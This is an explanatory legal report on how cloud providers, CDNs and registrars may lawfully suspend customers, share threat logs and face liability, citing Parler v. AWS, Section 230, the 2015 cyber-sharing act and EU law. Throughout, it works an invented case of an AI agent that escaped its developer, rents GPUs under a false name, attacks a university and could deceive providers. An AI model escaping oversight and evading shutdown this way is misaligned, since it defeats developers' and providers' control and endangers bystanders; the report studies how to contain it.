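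SSLMate, a company that manages security certificates for websites, lost access to Google Cloud once in 2024 and twice in the autumn of 2025. Its founder, Andrew Ayer, describes the first recovery in agwa.name's *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (2025). Google told him to write from the email address linked to the account, which the suspension had disabled, and asked for project identifiers that he could see only by logging in. After the third suspension he appealed on a Friday, and on Sunday Google extended the suspension to all of SSLMate's access. It began restoring service on Monday, shortly after his complaint reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular technology forum, so a customer without an audience might have waited longer. Google never told him why it had suspended the account.

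Google also accidentally erased the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, in 2024 because staff had left a setting blank, according to The Stack (2026). UniSuper would have lost all the data it stored with Google if it had not had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

These cases became public because the customers complained or were too large to ignore. They don't show how often providers suspend the wrong customer, or whether Google does it more often than AWS or Microsoft.

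### What a suspended customer can claim

The social network Parler brought several legal claims against AWS in 2021. On January 9, three days after supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend Parler's account at 11:59 p.m. the next day. AWS said Parler could not control posts that encouraged violence. AWS suspended the account overnight, and Parler sued on the morning of January 11.

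Parler asked the court to order AWS to restore service immediately, before AWS had a chance to respond. Judge Barbara Rothstein required Parler to notify AWS, held a video hearing on January 14 and denied the request on January 21. *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021) gives her reasons on three claims: breach of contract, interference with business and competition law.

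Parler argued that AWS breached their contract by not giving it 30 days to fix the problem. But another clause let AWS suspend or terminate immediately when a customer was in breach, and Parler did not deny that some posts broke the rules. It admitted a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. Because Parler did not dispute the violations, the ruling is less useful to a provider that has made a factual mistake. If a cloud company mistook a university laboratory for an escaped AI agent, the laboratory could deny breaking any rule, and the company would have to rely on a ground for suspension that requires only a reasonable belief.

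In 2021, AWS could also terminate immediately whenever it had grounds to suspend, so the judge saw no need to decide whether it had suspended or terminated the customer. The 30-day wait that now usually separates the two came later.

In a second lawsuit, Parler added a claim of bad faith. US courts generally read a duty of good faith into contracts, and this duty matters most when the contract leaves a decision to one side's judgment. Parler's *Complaint* (2021) claimed that AWS knew its accusations were false. It pointed out that AWS had recently signed a major contract with Twitter, Parler's main competitor, and said AWS had told Parler two days before the notice that its handling of problem posts was "okay". AWS maintained that it had raised its concerns repeatedly.

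An honest mistake would not normally be bad faith. A customer would have a stronger claim if a cloud company that also sells AI models used an emergency as an excuse to suspend a rival. If the provider recorded its evidence before acting, a court could more easily tell the two apart.

Under Washington law, a claim for interference with business requires that the defendant intentionally disrupted a business relationship for an improper purpose or by improper means. Rothstein found almost nothing to suggest either, and noted that exercising one's legal rights in good faith is not improper. In the invented case, the hospital-software firm has no contract with the cloud company, so it might sue for interference with its hospital contracts. It would have trouble showing an improper purpose if the cloud company had been trying to stop an AI agent.

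Parler's competition claim relied on the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Parler alleged that AWS had favored Twitter, but offered no evidence that the two companies had made any agreement. AWS was not yet hosting Twitter's main service, so it could not have suspended that service.

In an AI emergency, a customer might more easily prove an agreement among its providers, because the cloud company, the CDN and the registrar may have arranged to cut off service at the same time. The customer would still have to show that the arrangement was unreasonable. The companies could make that harder by sharing only evidence about the incident and each deciding for itself whether to suspend.

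### Getting service back

The preliminary injunction Parler wanted would have restored its service during the lawsuit. Rothstein found Parler's claims weak and also gave weight to AWS's argument that hosting the posts would endanger the public. Parler said the suspension threatened it with "extinction" but conceded that money could compensate for much of the harm. A hospital-software firm might have a better argument on this point, since money can't make up for delayed treatment.

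The judge took ten days to rule, which was quick for a contested case but too slow for a company that had lost its website. Parler relied on a Russian-owned service for a basic page (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). It returned in mid-February with a host called SkySilk, after at least six large providers had reportedly refused it (PYMNTS).

Parler dropped its federal lawsuit on March 2 and sued in a state court the same day, claiming to have lost hundreds of millions of dollars in annual advertising revenue. Amazon moved the new case to federal court by March 3, according to Law Street Media's *Parler Voluntarily Dismisses Federal Suit Against Amazon Web Services* (2021). The Chronicle reported that Rothstein later sent it back to the state court. No court appears to have published a final decision on whether AWS was entitled to suspend Parler. Customers in other countries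 have also gone to court over lost service, including the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy, which sued Microsoft in 2025.

### Damages caps and excluded losses

A customer that proves a wrongful suspension may still recover little. AWS's June 2026 agreement excludes compensation for lost profits, revenue, customers and goodwill, and for the service being unavailable. It caps any other compensation at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. AWS also gives no service credits, which are partial refunds for downtime, for any period of suspension.

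Railway says it spends about $2 million a month on Google Cloud. If its contract used AWS's wording, Google's liability would be capped at about $24 million, a year of Railway's spending, and would exclude most of what Railway probably lost, such as revenue and customers. Under the same terms, a customer that paid $500 a month could recover at most $6,000, which might not cover a lawyer's fees.

AWS's liability cap does not apply where the law forbids it. Many countries don't let a company limit its liability for deliberate wrongdoing, and some extend this to gross negligence, which might include suspending a hospital supplier without checking an anonymous report. Large customers may also have negotiated higher caps.

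A liability cap does not bind people who never signed the contract. If a suspension delayed a patient's treatment, the patient could try to sue the cloud company for negligence, but might struggle to show that it owed them a duty of care. AWS's agreement makes customers cover its losses from outsiders' claims about their use of the service. The company in the invented case could try to use a clause like this to pass the cost to the reseller, which would object that the company's own mistake had caused the harm.

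### Reasons and complaints under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives customers some rights that do not depend on the contract. A hosting company, including a cloud company, must give reasons when it suspends a customer because the customer's information is illegal or breaks the company's terms. The reasons must include the facts and the rule behind the decision, whether software made it, and how the customer can challenge it. They are due by the day the suspension takes effect, so a provider can suspend the service first and explain later that day.

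The act protects customers who are in the EU, wherever the provider is. It would not protect a reseller in Texas just because the reseller rents machines in Frankfurt. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a customer suspended for what its program did, such as attacking a university, rather than for information it stored.

The act's complaint procedure covers fewer companies. Online platforms, which publish users' information, must accept complaints for at least six months after a decision, and they can't leave the review entirely to software. Their users can also go to an independent dispute body. Under the act's preamble, a cloud company that only supplies the infrastructure behind a website is not normally an online platform. A suspended cloud customer would therefore usually get reasons for the suspension but have to rely on the provider's own appeal process or a court.

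All providers covered by the act must apply their terms proportionately, and customers can seek compensation for losses caused by a breach. An EU reseller might argue that suspending its whole account was disproportionate if the cloud company could easily have stopped only the agent's 200 machines.

### Liability for doing nothing

A provider can also be sued for leaving a dangerous customer online, but US courts are generally reluctant to hold a company liable for harm done by someone else. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the Islamic State's supporters. The Court found no general duty to cut off customers after learning that they were using a service for illegal purposes.

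Warnings matter more under some other laws. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the hosting company Akanoc Solutions, which had kept serving websites that sold counterfeit Louis Vuitton goods after repeated complaints. The court set damages for the trademark infringement at $10.5 million. No comparable rule clearly covers an escaped AI agent that breaks into a university, so the university would probably have to argue that the provider was negligent.

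In the EU, hosting companies are generally not liable for illegal information they store for customers until they know about it, and they then have to act quickly to keep that protection. Losing it does not automatically make a company liable, because the victim still needs a claim under national law. German courts, for example, may expect someone who controls a source of danger to take reasonable steps to protect others. A clear report from the AI developer, with evidence, would therefore put the Frankfurt cloud company in a weaker position than a vague anonymous complaint would.

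The contract's cap would not limit the university's claim, because the university is not a customer. AWS's wording would let the cloud company demand repayment from the reseller, but a small reseller might go bankrupt before paying.

### An invented calculation

In the invented case, someone reports that the reseller's account contains an escaped AI agent. The cloud company can't tell which machines the agent is using and must either suspend the whole account or wait. The figures below are also invented:

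- If the report is false, a suspension costs the reseller and the hospital-software firm $8 million.
- If the report is true and the company waits, the agent does $50 million of damage to outsiders. There is a 10 percent chance that a court makes the company pay for all of it, so its average cost is $5 million.
- The reseller paid the company $1 million in the past year, which is also the damages cap.

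For simplicity, customers always sue and win after a mistaken suspension, and the company owes nothing if the report was true. Suspending is then cheaper for the company when:

(1 − probability that the report is true) × cost of a mistaken suspension < probability that the report is true × $5 million

| Probability that the report is true | Average cost of suspending, no cap | Average cost of suspending, with cap | Average cost of waiting |
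|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7.6 million | $0.95 million | $0.25 million |
| 20% | $6.4 million | $0.8 million | $1 million |
| 50% | $4 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 80% | $1.6 million | $0.2 million | $4 million |

Without a cap, waiting saves the company money unless the report is at least 62 percent likely to be true. With the cap, the threshold falls to 17 percent. If the company had to bear all the harm on both sides, the threshold would be 14 percent. The cap therefore brings the company's interest close to everyone else's, but this result depends on the figures chosen.

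The result depends just as much on liability for waiting. If the chance of having to pay the outsiders were 1 percent instead of 10, the threshold with the cap would rise from 17 percent to 67 percent. If there were no chance of having to pay them, suspending would never save the company money, however low the cap. If customers won only one case in five after a mistaken suspension, the threshold with the cap and a 10 percent chance of liability would be about 4 percent, and the company would have an incentive to suspend the hospital software on very weak evidence.

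The average costs in the table also leave out business losses. Losing a large customer after a mistaken suspension may cost the provider more than any lawsuit, and Railway has said it will keep Google Cloud only as a backup. An employee may also expect more trouble for suspending a major customer by mistake than for waiting for a manager.

Fear of lawsuits is therefore unlikely to be the main thing that stops a cloud company from acting under standard terms. Those terms give it wide discretion and limit the damages it would pay, and Google's automated suspensions suggest liability is not a strong deterrent. The fear is more reasonable for registrars or CDNs with less protective terms, for providers with large negotiated contracts, and for providers whose mistakes could injure patients. Many providers may hesitate mainly because they can't verify the reports they receive and have little legal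 reason to act on them.

Better isolation would help even if the law stayed the same. If the cloud company could stop only the 200 GPUs, the hospital software would stay online. If a wrongful suspension then cost the GPUs' user $200,000, suspending would be cheaper than waiting whenever the report was at least 4 percent likely to be true, even without a cap.

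## Which existing laws protect a provider that acts in good faith

Besides the damages caps in providers' contracts, some laws bar lawsuits over particular acts if the provider acted in good faith, meaning that it honestly believed its stated reason. Legislators wrote these laws to address offensive posts, pirated films and computer intrusions, so a company that stops an AI agent has to fit its actions into wording meant for something else.

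### Section 230 and "objectionable" material

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's libelous message because it screened its message boards. A service that screened nothing would have faced less legal risk. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its best-known rule, subsection (c)(1), generally prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of what other people post. Subsection (c)(2) protects services that restrict access to material.

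Section 230(c)(2)(A) of Title 47 of the U.S. Code (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*) bars civil liability for action "voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict access to material that the provider considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It covers any provider of an "interactive computer service", which includes systems that give multiple users access to a server. Cloud companies, hosting companies and CDNs easily fit that definition, but a company that only sells chips probably doesn't.

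*Section 230*, the Congressional Research Service's legal overview for Congress, reports that courts have used the subsection to dismiss claims over suspended accounts, blocked bulk email and rejected advertisements, including claims for breach of contract. The law does not define good faith. Some judges have asked whether the provider believed the reason it gave, and have let cases continue when a customer alleged that the real motive was to hurt a competitor. A mistake alone may not amount to bad faith, but one court thought a provider might have acted in bad faith because it ignored a user's repeated requests for an explanation. Silence like Google's toward SSLMate could therefore weaken a provider's defense.

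Courts also disagree about what counts as "objectionable". Some largely let the provider decide, because the law protects restricting material that the provider "considers" objectionable, and these courts have accepted that spam and malware qualify. Others think Congress meant offensive content. One court refused to protect YouTube for removing a video whose view count had allegedly been inflated, because a false view count is not offensive in the way that obscenity or harassment is.

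### Zango and Enigma

Subsection (c)(2)(B) protects companies that give others the technical means to block such material, and it doesn't mention good faith. Zango's software gave people free videos and games in return for viewing advertisements. Zango sued Kaspersky after Kaspersky's security program blocked the software as adware. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Kaspersky. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a company could use this immunity to block its competitors secretly. For more than ten years afterward, no court relied on Fisher's concern to hold that a maker of security software could be liable, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit restricts immunity for filtering objectionable content*.

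That changed with the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019). Both companies sold security software, and Malwarebytes had begun flagging Enigma's programs as potentially unwanted. Enigma claimed that Malwarebytes did this to take Enigma's customers. The court held that "otherwise objectionable" does not include software that a provider objects to for anticompetitive reasons. It ruled only that Enigma's allegations were enough for the case to continue, and did not decide whether Malwarebytes had such a motive.

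The law professor Eric Goldman argued in *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous* that the decision would paralyze security companies and expose them to more lawsuits. Later events give his worry some support. The lower court dismissed the case again, but the Ninth Circuit revived it a second time in June 2023, almost seven years after Enigma sued. Goldman pointed out in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity* that a visiting judge had cast the deciding vote, and he expected the lower court to dismiss the case once more. Even if Malwarebytes eventually wins, its immunity has not protected it from a long lawsuit.

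### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

This US law gives private companies permission to do certain things for cybersecurity purposes. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lists them:

- A company may monitor its own systems and the information on them. It may monitor someone else's system with the owner's written consent.
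- It may operate defensive measures on its own systems to protect its own rights or property. With another owner's written consent, it may do the same on that owner's systems to protect the owner.
- It may share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with other companies and the government, or receive them.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of breaking through a security control. A defensive measure is anything that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat. Blocking an attacker's address is one example.

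The act protects companies from lawsuits over only some of the actions it permits. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to dismiss claims over monitoring and over "the sharing or receipt of a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure", but it does not mention operating a defensive measure. If one cloud company writes a rule that blocks an agent's traffic and sends the rule to another company, the act protects the first for sending it and the second for receiving it. It doesn't protect either company from lawsuits over using the rule to cut off a customer.

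A provider could still argue that the permission itself is a defense, because it applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and the act overrides state laws that restrict an activity it authorizes. That argument might defeat a state-law claim for interference with business, but it would not defeat a claim for breach of contract, because the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* section leaves contracts and terms of service in force. No court appears to have decided how far the argument goes.

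The permission for defensive measures also has a gap when an agent attacks outsiders, because a company may use such a measure on its own system only to protect its own rights or property. If an agent rents machines from a cloud company and uses them to attack a university, the cloud company would have to argue that the attack harms it too, perhaps because other networks may start blocking its addresses. The monitoring and sharing permissions have no such limit, so a company may use them to protect anybody's system.

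Before sharing an indicator, a company must check for and remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does so. To get the liability shield for sharing with the federal government, it must ordinarily report through a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, so an email sent straight to an FBI agent would usually not be protected. The act doesn't require companies to share anything or to act on what they receive, so a provider that joins a sharing group does not take on a new legal duty by reading its warnings.

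Companies are also exempt from antitrust law when they exchange indicators or help each other prevent, investigate or reduce a threat. That would help a cloud company, a CDN and a registrar that compare evidence about an agent. But the act does not permit boycotts, so the exemption might not cover an agreement to cut off the customer.

### The act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it

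The act originally ran until September 30, 2025. It lapsed during the government shutdown that autumn and again briefly in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has since extended it through temporary funding laws, most recently until December 11, 2026, as Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported on November 23.

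The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the cyber information-sharing law through 2035 and add a definition of artificial intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On November 1, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal in the final bill. The leaders had not released that bill's text in early December. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked long-term renewal because he wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)).

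A company that shared indicators while the act was in force, for example on December 10, would stay protected after a lapse, but one that shared them during a lapse could not count on protection. Senator Gary Peters proposed covering the first lapse retroactively.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. He believed the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, although he would like Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. The Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, Gold Eagle, also relies on the act's protections, according to a letter from industry groups quoted by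 Federal News Network.

### The copyright takedown shield

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects online services in unusually broad terms. Under 17 U.S.C. 512(g), a service provider is not liable "to any person for any claim" based on its good-faith removal or disabling of material or activity that someone claims infringes copyright. The protection also applies when the facts make infringement apparent, and it holds even if a court later finds no infringement.

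If the provider took material down after a formal notice from a copyright owner, it must promptly tell the customer, who can send a counter-notice. The provider must then restore the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the copyright owner has sued by then. An AI agent that sent a valid counter-notice could therefore have its files back within three weeks. A counter-notice must include a name, an address and a statement under penalty of perjury, but the provider might not notice a false identity.

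Copyright law's protection for providers that remove material in good faith could be useful against an agent running a stolen model. In 2023 Meta used a copyright notice to make GitHub remove a program that downloaded leaked copies of its LLaMA model. Whether anyone can own copyright in a model's weights is unsettled, because a computer sets the numbers during training. The provider doesn't need to resolve that question, since the protection covers material that the developer only claims is infringing.

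The developer carries some risk, because someone who knowingly makes a false copyright claim can owe damages to the customer and the provider. In 2004 a federal court held that Diebold, a maker of voting machines, had done this when it used copyright notices to suppress leaked emails about flaws in its products. A developer that openly released its model could not honestly claim infringement just because an agent was running a copy within the license terms.

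### Emergency disclosure to governments

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer communication or cloud services to the public from revealing the contents of customers' communications. They also may not give customer records to a US government body without legal process. An exception in 18 U.S.C. 2702 allows both kinds of disclosure if the provider believes "in good faith" that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

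The exception does not require a provider to disclose anything. Another part of the act bars lawsuits over disclosures that comply with the act, and courts have applied this bar to emergency disclosures. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Verizon. The company had given a man's phone records to police investigating a shooting, after a detective sent an emergency request. Verizon did not have to conduct its own investigation of the shooting.

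The danger must be physical. The threats that Cloudflare described before blocking Kiwi Farms would probably have qualified, but the intrusion at Hugging Face probably would not have. The agent in the invented case would meet the test if it interfered with hospital software in a way that could harm patients.

The exception allows a provider to disclose the contents of messages and files only to US federal, state and local authorities. A cloud company could not use it to give an agent's files to the Frankfurt police, and might have to go through US officials or a formal request between governments.

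### Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU rule that shields hosting companies from liability until they know about illegal content could discourage them from looking for it. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act reduces that problem. A provider does not lose its protection solely because it searches for illegal content, removes it or disables access to it, as long as it acts diligently and in good faith. Under the act's preamble, diligence includes acting objectively and proportionately and guarding against the removal of legal content. Article 7 covers cloud companies, CDNs, registrars and registries.

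The EU's highest court had already held, in a 2021 judgment involving YouTube and the file-hosting service Uploaded, that a platform does not lose its protection merely because it uses technology to detect copyright infringement. But once a search finds something illegal, the provider knows about it and the ordinary rule applies.

Article 7 protects a provider against claims by people harmed by a customer's illegal content. It doesn't prevent the customer from suing over a mistaken suspension, and EU law has no general equivalent of Section 230(c)(2).

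### How the protections compare

| Law | Who can use it | What it protects | Main conditions | Would it stop a suspended customer's lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230(c)(2)(A) | Online services, including clouds and CDNs | Restricting "objectionable" material | Voluntary action in good faith | Possibly |
| 2015 act: monitoring and sharing | Private companies | Watching systems and exchanging threat indicators | Cybersecurity purpose; removal of unrelated personal information; act still in force | Only claims about the monitoring or sharing |
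| 2015 act: defensive measures | Private companies | Gives permission but no liability shield | Own systems, or written consent | No, if the claim is breach of contract |
| 17 U.S.C. 512(g) | Online service providers | Disabling material that allegedly infringes copyright | Good faith; counter-notice procedure after a formal notice | Yes, for that material |
| 18 U.S.C. 2702 | Communication and cloud services open to the public | Emergency disclosure to US authorities | Good-faith belief in danger of death or serious injury | No |
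| Digital Services Act, Article 7 | Online intermediaries serving the EU | Searching for and removing illegal content | Good faith and diligence | No |

In the invented case, US law protects the cloud company well if it passes technical logs to another provider. Its right to suspend the GPUs comes mainly from the contract, and accessing someone else's machine exposes the company to civil claims and prosecution.

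### Suspending the 200 GPUs

Section 230 is the most likely source of extra protection for the suspension, but it may not apply. The cloud company would have to persuade a court that a running AI model is "material" and that stopping the machines restricts access to it. It would have a reasonable argument if the agent were storing malware or attacking a university, since courts have accepted malware as objectionable. If the agent were only paying its bills and producing text, a court might decide that Congress did not intend the law to cover this. AWS raised Section 230 against Parler in 2021, but the judge denied Parler's request for an injunction without relying on that defense.

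*Enigma* would matter if the workload belonged to a rival AI developer, because a court could deny immunity to a cloud company that used the emergency as an excuse to hurt a competitor.

The 2015 act permits the company to block traffic or stop machines on its own system, but limits whose rights the company may act to protect. It does not bar the reseller's claim for breach of contract. Under Article 7, the company would keep its EU hosting protection if it searched for the agent, but the reseller could still sue. The emergency disclosure law does not cover suspension.

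If the developer sent a notice stating that the agent was running a stolen copy of its model, copyright law might protect the provider from liability for disabling that copy. The provider should first preserve the evidence and disconnect the machines, because it will soon have to tell the customer what it has done.

These laws protect a narrow suspension much better than a broad one. If the company suspended the whole reseller account, it would also cut off the hospital-software firm. The company would not consider that firm's software objectionable, and nobody would have claimed that it infringed copyright. Neither shield clearly covers harm to a bystander, so the company would have to rely on its contract with the reseller and on general defenses to negligence.

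### Passing logs to another provider

The cloud company might warn another provider that may be hosting a copy of the agent by sending it a list of network addresses and connection times. If the agent has attacked the university, the addresses it used would probably count as threat indicators. The 2015 act would then allow the sharing, protect both companies from lawsuits over it under US law, and exempt the exchange from antitrust law.

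That protection is less certain before the agent attacks anyone. The act defines a threat as an action that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security of a computer system or its information. Evidence that the agent broke out of its developer's systems should meet this definition, but evidence that it rented GPUs under a false name may not, because the act excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service.

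If the 2015 act lapsed, the cloud company could still give another company records that contain no message contents, because the Stored Communications Act restricts those records only when a government body receives them. But the cloud company would lose the 2015 act's liability protection, and the reseller could sue if the disclosure breached the contract or a privacy policy.

Contents are harder to share. They include the agent's messages and files, and might include a copy of its memory. The provider could share contents that qualify as threat indicators, but a complete memory copy would probably contain much more. The reseller, as the cloud company's customer, could consent to the sharing, which would avoid much of the difficulty under US law.

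A US liability shield may not protect the cloud company in a German court. The machines are in Frankfurt, and the logs might identify hospital staff or patients if the agent and the hospital-software firm shared equipment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to use personal data for legitimate interests, and its preamble lists network security as one, provided the use is strictly necessary and proportionate. The cloud company could defend a list of the agent's addresses more easily than a full day's logs from the reseller's account.

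### Reaching into a machine the provider does not own

The cloud company might find a password for the agent's coordinating server in the memory of the 200 machines. An engineer could use it to log in and shut down the server within a minute, but the server belongs to another hosting company, so this would probably be a crime in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorized access. It also prohibits sending commands that intentionally damage a computer, which includes making it unavailable. The law exempts authorized investigations by law enforcement, but not private companies with good intentions.

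None of the protections in the table would change this. The 2015 act's definition of "defensive measure" excludes anything that gives unauthorized access to someone else's system or makes it unusable. Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but that covers testing for and investigating security flaws, not shutting down an agent's server.

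German law also prohibits unauthorized access to protected data and the deletion or suppression of other people's data. A person who acts to prevent a serious and immediate danger may have a defense of necessity if there was no other way to prevent it and the interest protected clearly outweighs the one harmed. This defense might excuse an engineer who shut down a server to save a patient's life. It would be a poor basis for company policy, because a court would decide only afterward whether the engineer had another option.

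Police can sometimes do what a company can't. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete malicious files from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange mail servers in the United States without asking their owners first. Getting such a warrant takes time, and a US warrant would not settle whether the FBI could act on a server in another country.

The quickest lawful route is usually to ask the hosting company, which can switch off its machine under its own contract. If it lacks the staff or skill, it can give written consent for the cloud company's engineers to do it. The 2015 act permits defensive measures on another company's system with that consent, as long as they protect that company's rights or property. The cloud company would still need to check that the person consenting had the authority to do so, because the agent could reply to an emailed request for consent.

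## When governments give a provider opposite orders

A US cloud company with machines in Frankfurt has to follow both American and German law, and usually it can. Sometimes one government demands data that another protects, or orders a cut-off that another forbids. A government or court may also demand that a provider resume a service it has stopped. Companies and courts have dealt with all three kinds of conflict, mostly over months or years. None of the disputes described here involved an AI system, but many of the same laws would apply if one did.

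### One government demands data that another protects

In December 2013, US investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account. Microsoft handed over the records it kept in the United States but refused to retrieve the messages from its data center in Dublin, because it thought a US warrant did not reach Ireland. A federal court in New York disagreed and held the company in contempt. In July 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, sided with Microsoft in *Microsoft v. U.S.*

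The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but never decided it, because Congress changed the law the next month with the *CLOUD Act* (2018). The act requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control, wherever they store it. The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* calls this a clarification of existing law, although the appeals court had ruled against the government on this point.

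The act lets a provider ask a US judge to cancel or narrow a demand for the contents of a customer's communications. The provider must believe that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure might break the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The provider has 14 days to file, according to Morgan Lewis' *Government Requests for Data* (2018). The judge can grant the request only after finding that disclosure would break that foreign law, that the customer is foreign, and that the interests of justice favor the provider. To decide the last point, the judge weighs both countries' interests, the penalties the provider faces, the customer's ties to the United States and the importance of the data. Meanwhile, the provider must preserve the data but need not produce it unless the court finds that investigators need it immediately, according to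 a summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2703*.

Under the *CLOUD Act*, a foreign government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement in force with the United States and gives providers similar chances to object. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, and the EU was still negotiating one in 2025. Without an agreement, a provider can rely only on comity, courts' traditional respect for other countries' laws, which the act did not change. In April 2025, Microsoft assured European customers that the 2018 act "guarantees our right to object" to demands that conflict with EU law. This assurance was weaker than it seemed, because Microsoft could object to a demand for German data but could not count on the statutory procedure or the pause that comes with it.

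EU law can require a provider to withhold data that a foreign government orders it to hand over. Article 32 of the EU's *Data Act* (2023), which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data that cloud companies hold in the EU. Providers must take adequate technical, organizational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from getting this data where that would conflict with EU or national law, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Unlawful international governmental access and transfer of non-personal data*. A foreign court order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one country's authorities collect evidence for another's. The United States has such treaties with Germany and the EU.

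If no treaty supports an order and obeying it would conflict with EU or national law, Article 32 allows disclosure only if the order is specific, proportionate and reasoned. A court in the foreign country must also be able to review the provider's objection and take account of the legal interests that EU law protects. The provider may then hand over only the minimum data, and must tell the customer first unless this would defeat a law-enforcement purpose. That exception would matter if the customer were an escaped AI agent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately limits giving personal data to foreign authorities.

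### One government orders a cut-off that another forbids

The EU's blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids EU companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. The EU's highest court first interpreted it in a dispute over phone and internet service. Telekom Deutschland supplied the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, which the Iranian state owns. After the United States put the bank back on its sanctions list in November 2018, Telekom ended the contracts early, according to Mayer Brown (2021). Its parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States.

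The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20* (2021) held that the EU Blocking Statute's ban on obeying certain US sanctions applies even when no US official has ordered the company to do anything. Customers can also rely on the ban in civil lawsuits. German law let Telekom end the contracts without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggested that Telekom was obeying US sanctions, it had to prove it had another reason. A national court can cancel a termination that breaks the statute and order the company to keep performing the contract, as Plesner's *First ruling on the EU Blocking Statute against US secondary sanctions* (2021) explains.

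Under the judgment, a company need not continue service if doing so would cause it disproportionate economic loss. It can also ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the foreign sanctions, and a court may hold a failure to ask against the company. The Hamburg court that referred the case thought the Commission granted such permission sparingly, according to Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20*.

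Under the reasoning in Bank Melli, a provider's reason for suspending service in an AI emergency can decide whether the suspension is lawful. A cloud company that cuts off an AI agent because its own engineers have seen an attack is enforcing its contract, even if a US agency has asked for the same thing. The company should write down its reason before the agency's letter arrives, or at least separately from it.

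The statute covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex (Elvinger Hoss, *Foreign sanctions*, 2022). Since 2018 the list has consisted of US measures on Cuba and Iran, so a US order against an AI agent would fall outside it. The Commission can add laws to the annex, but Parliament and the member states have time to object. The Commission's June 6, 2018 decision to update the Iran entries took effect on August 7.

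China has broader rules. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids any organization to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organizations, and those harmed can sue in Chinese courts. Unlike the EU statute, the law is not limited to a list of foreign measures. Regulations issued in March 2025 allow officials to summon a company that violates this ban and order it to change its conduct. If the United States ordered a cloud company to stop a Chinese developer's workload in Singapore, the company might face a lawsuit in China. Chinese authorities have already questioned NVIDIA over alleged kill switches in its H20 chip. A company with no staff, customers or assets in China could probably ignore the risk.

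### The prosecutor's email account

On February 6, 2025, President Trump ordered sanctions against Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. Justice Info's *Life under sanctions* (2026) recounts a May 2025 Associated Press report that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, denied that the company had stopped serving the court.

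Both versions could be true, because a provider can keep serving an organization while one person loses access. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court during a process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", which does not identify who disconnected him. In February 2026 a Microsoft legal director, Hugh Milward, told a UK parliamentary committee that the ICC had made the decision, but Microsoft then asked for the record to be changed, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

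heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* relays a report that Microsoft now leaves such cut-offs to the customer. That suits a court whose official is under sanctions. It would be a bad rule for an account that an AI agent has taken over, since the agent would be answering for the customer.

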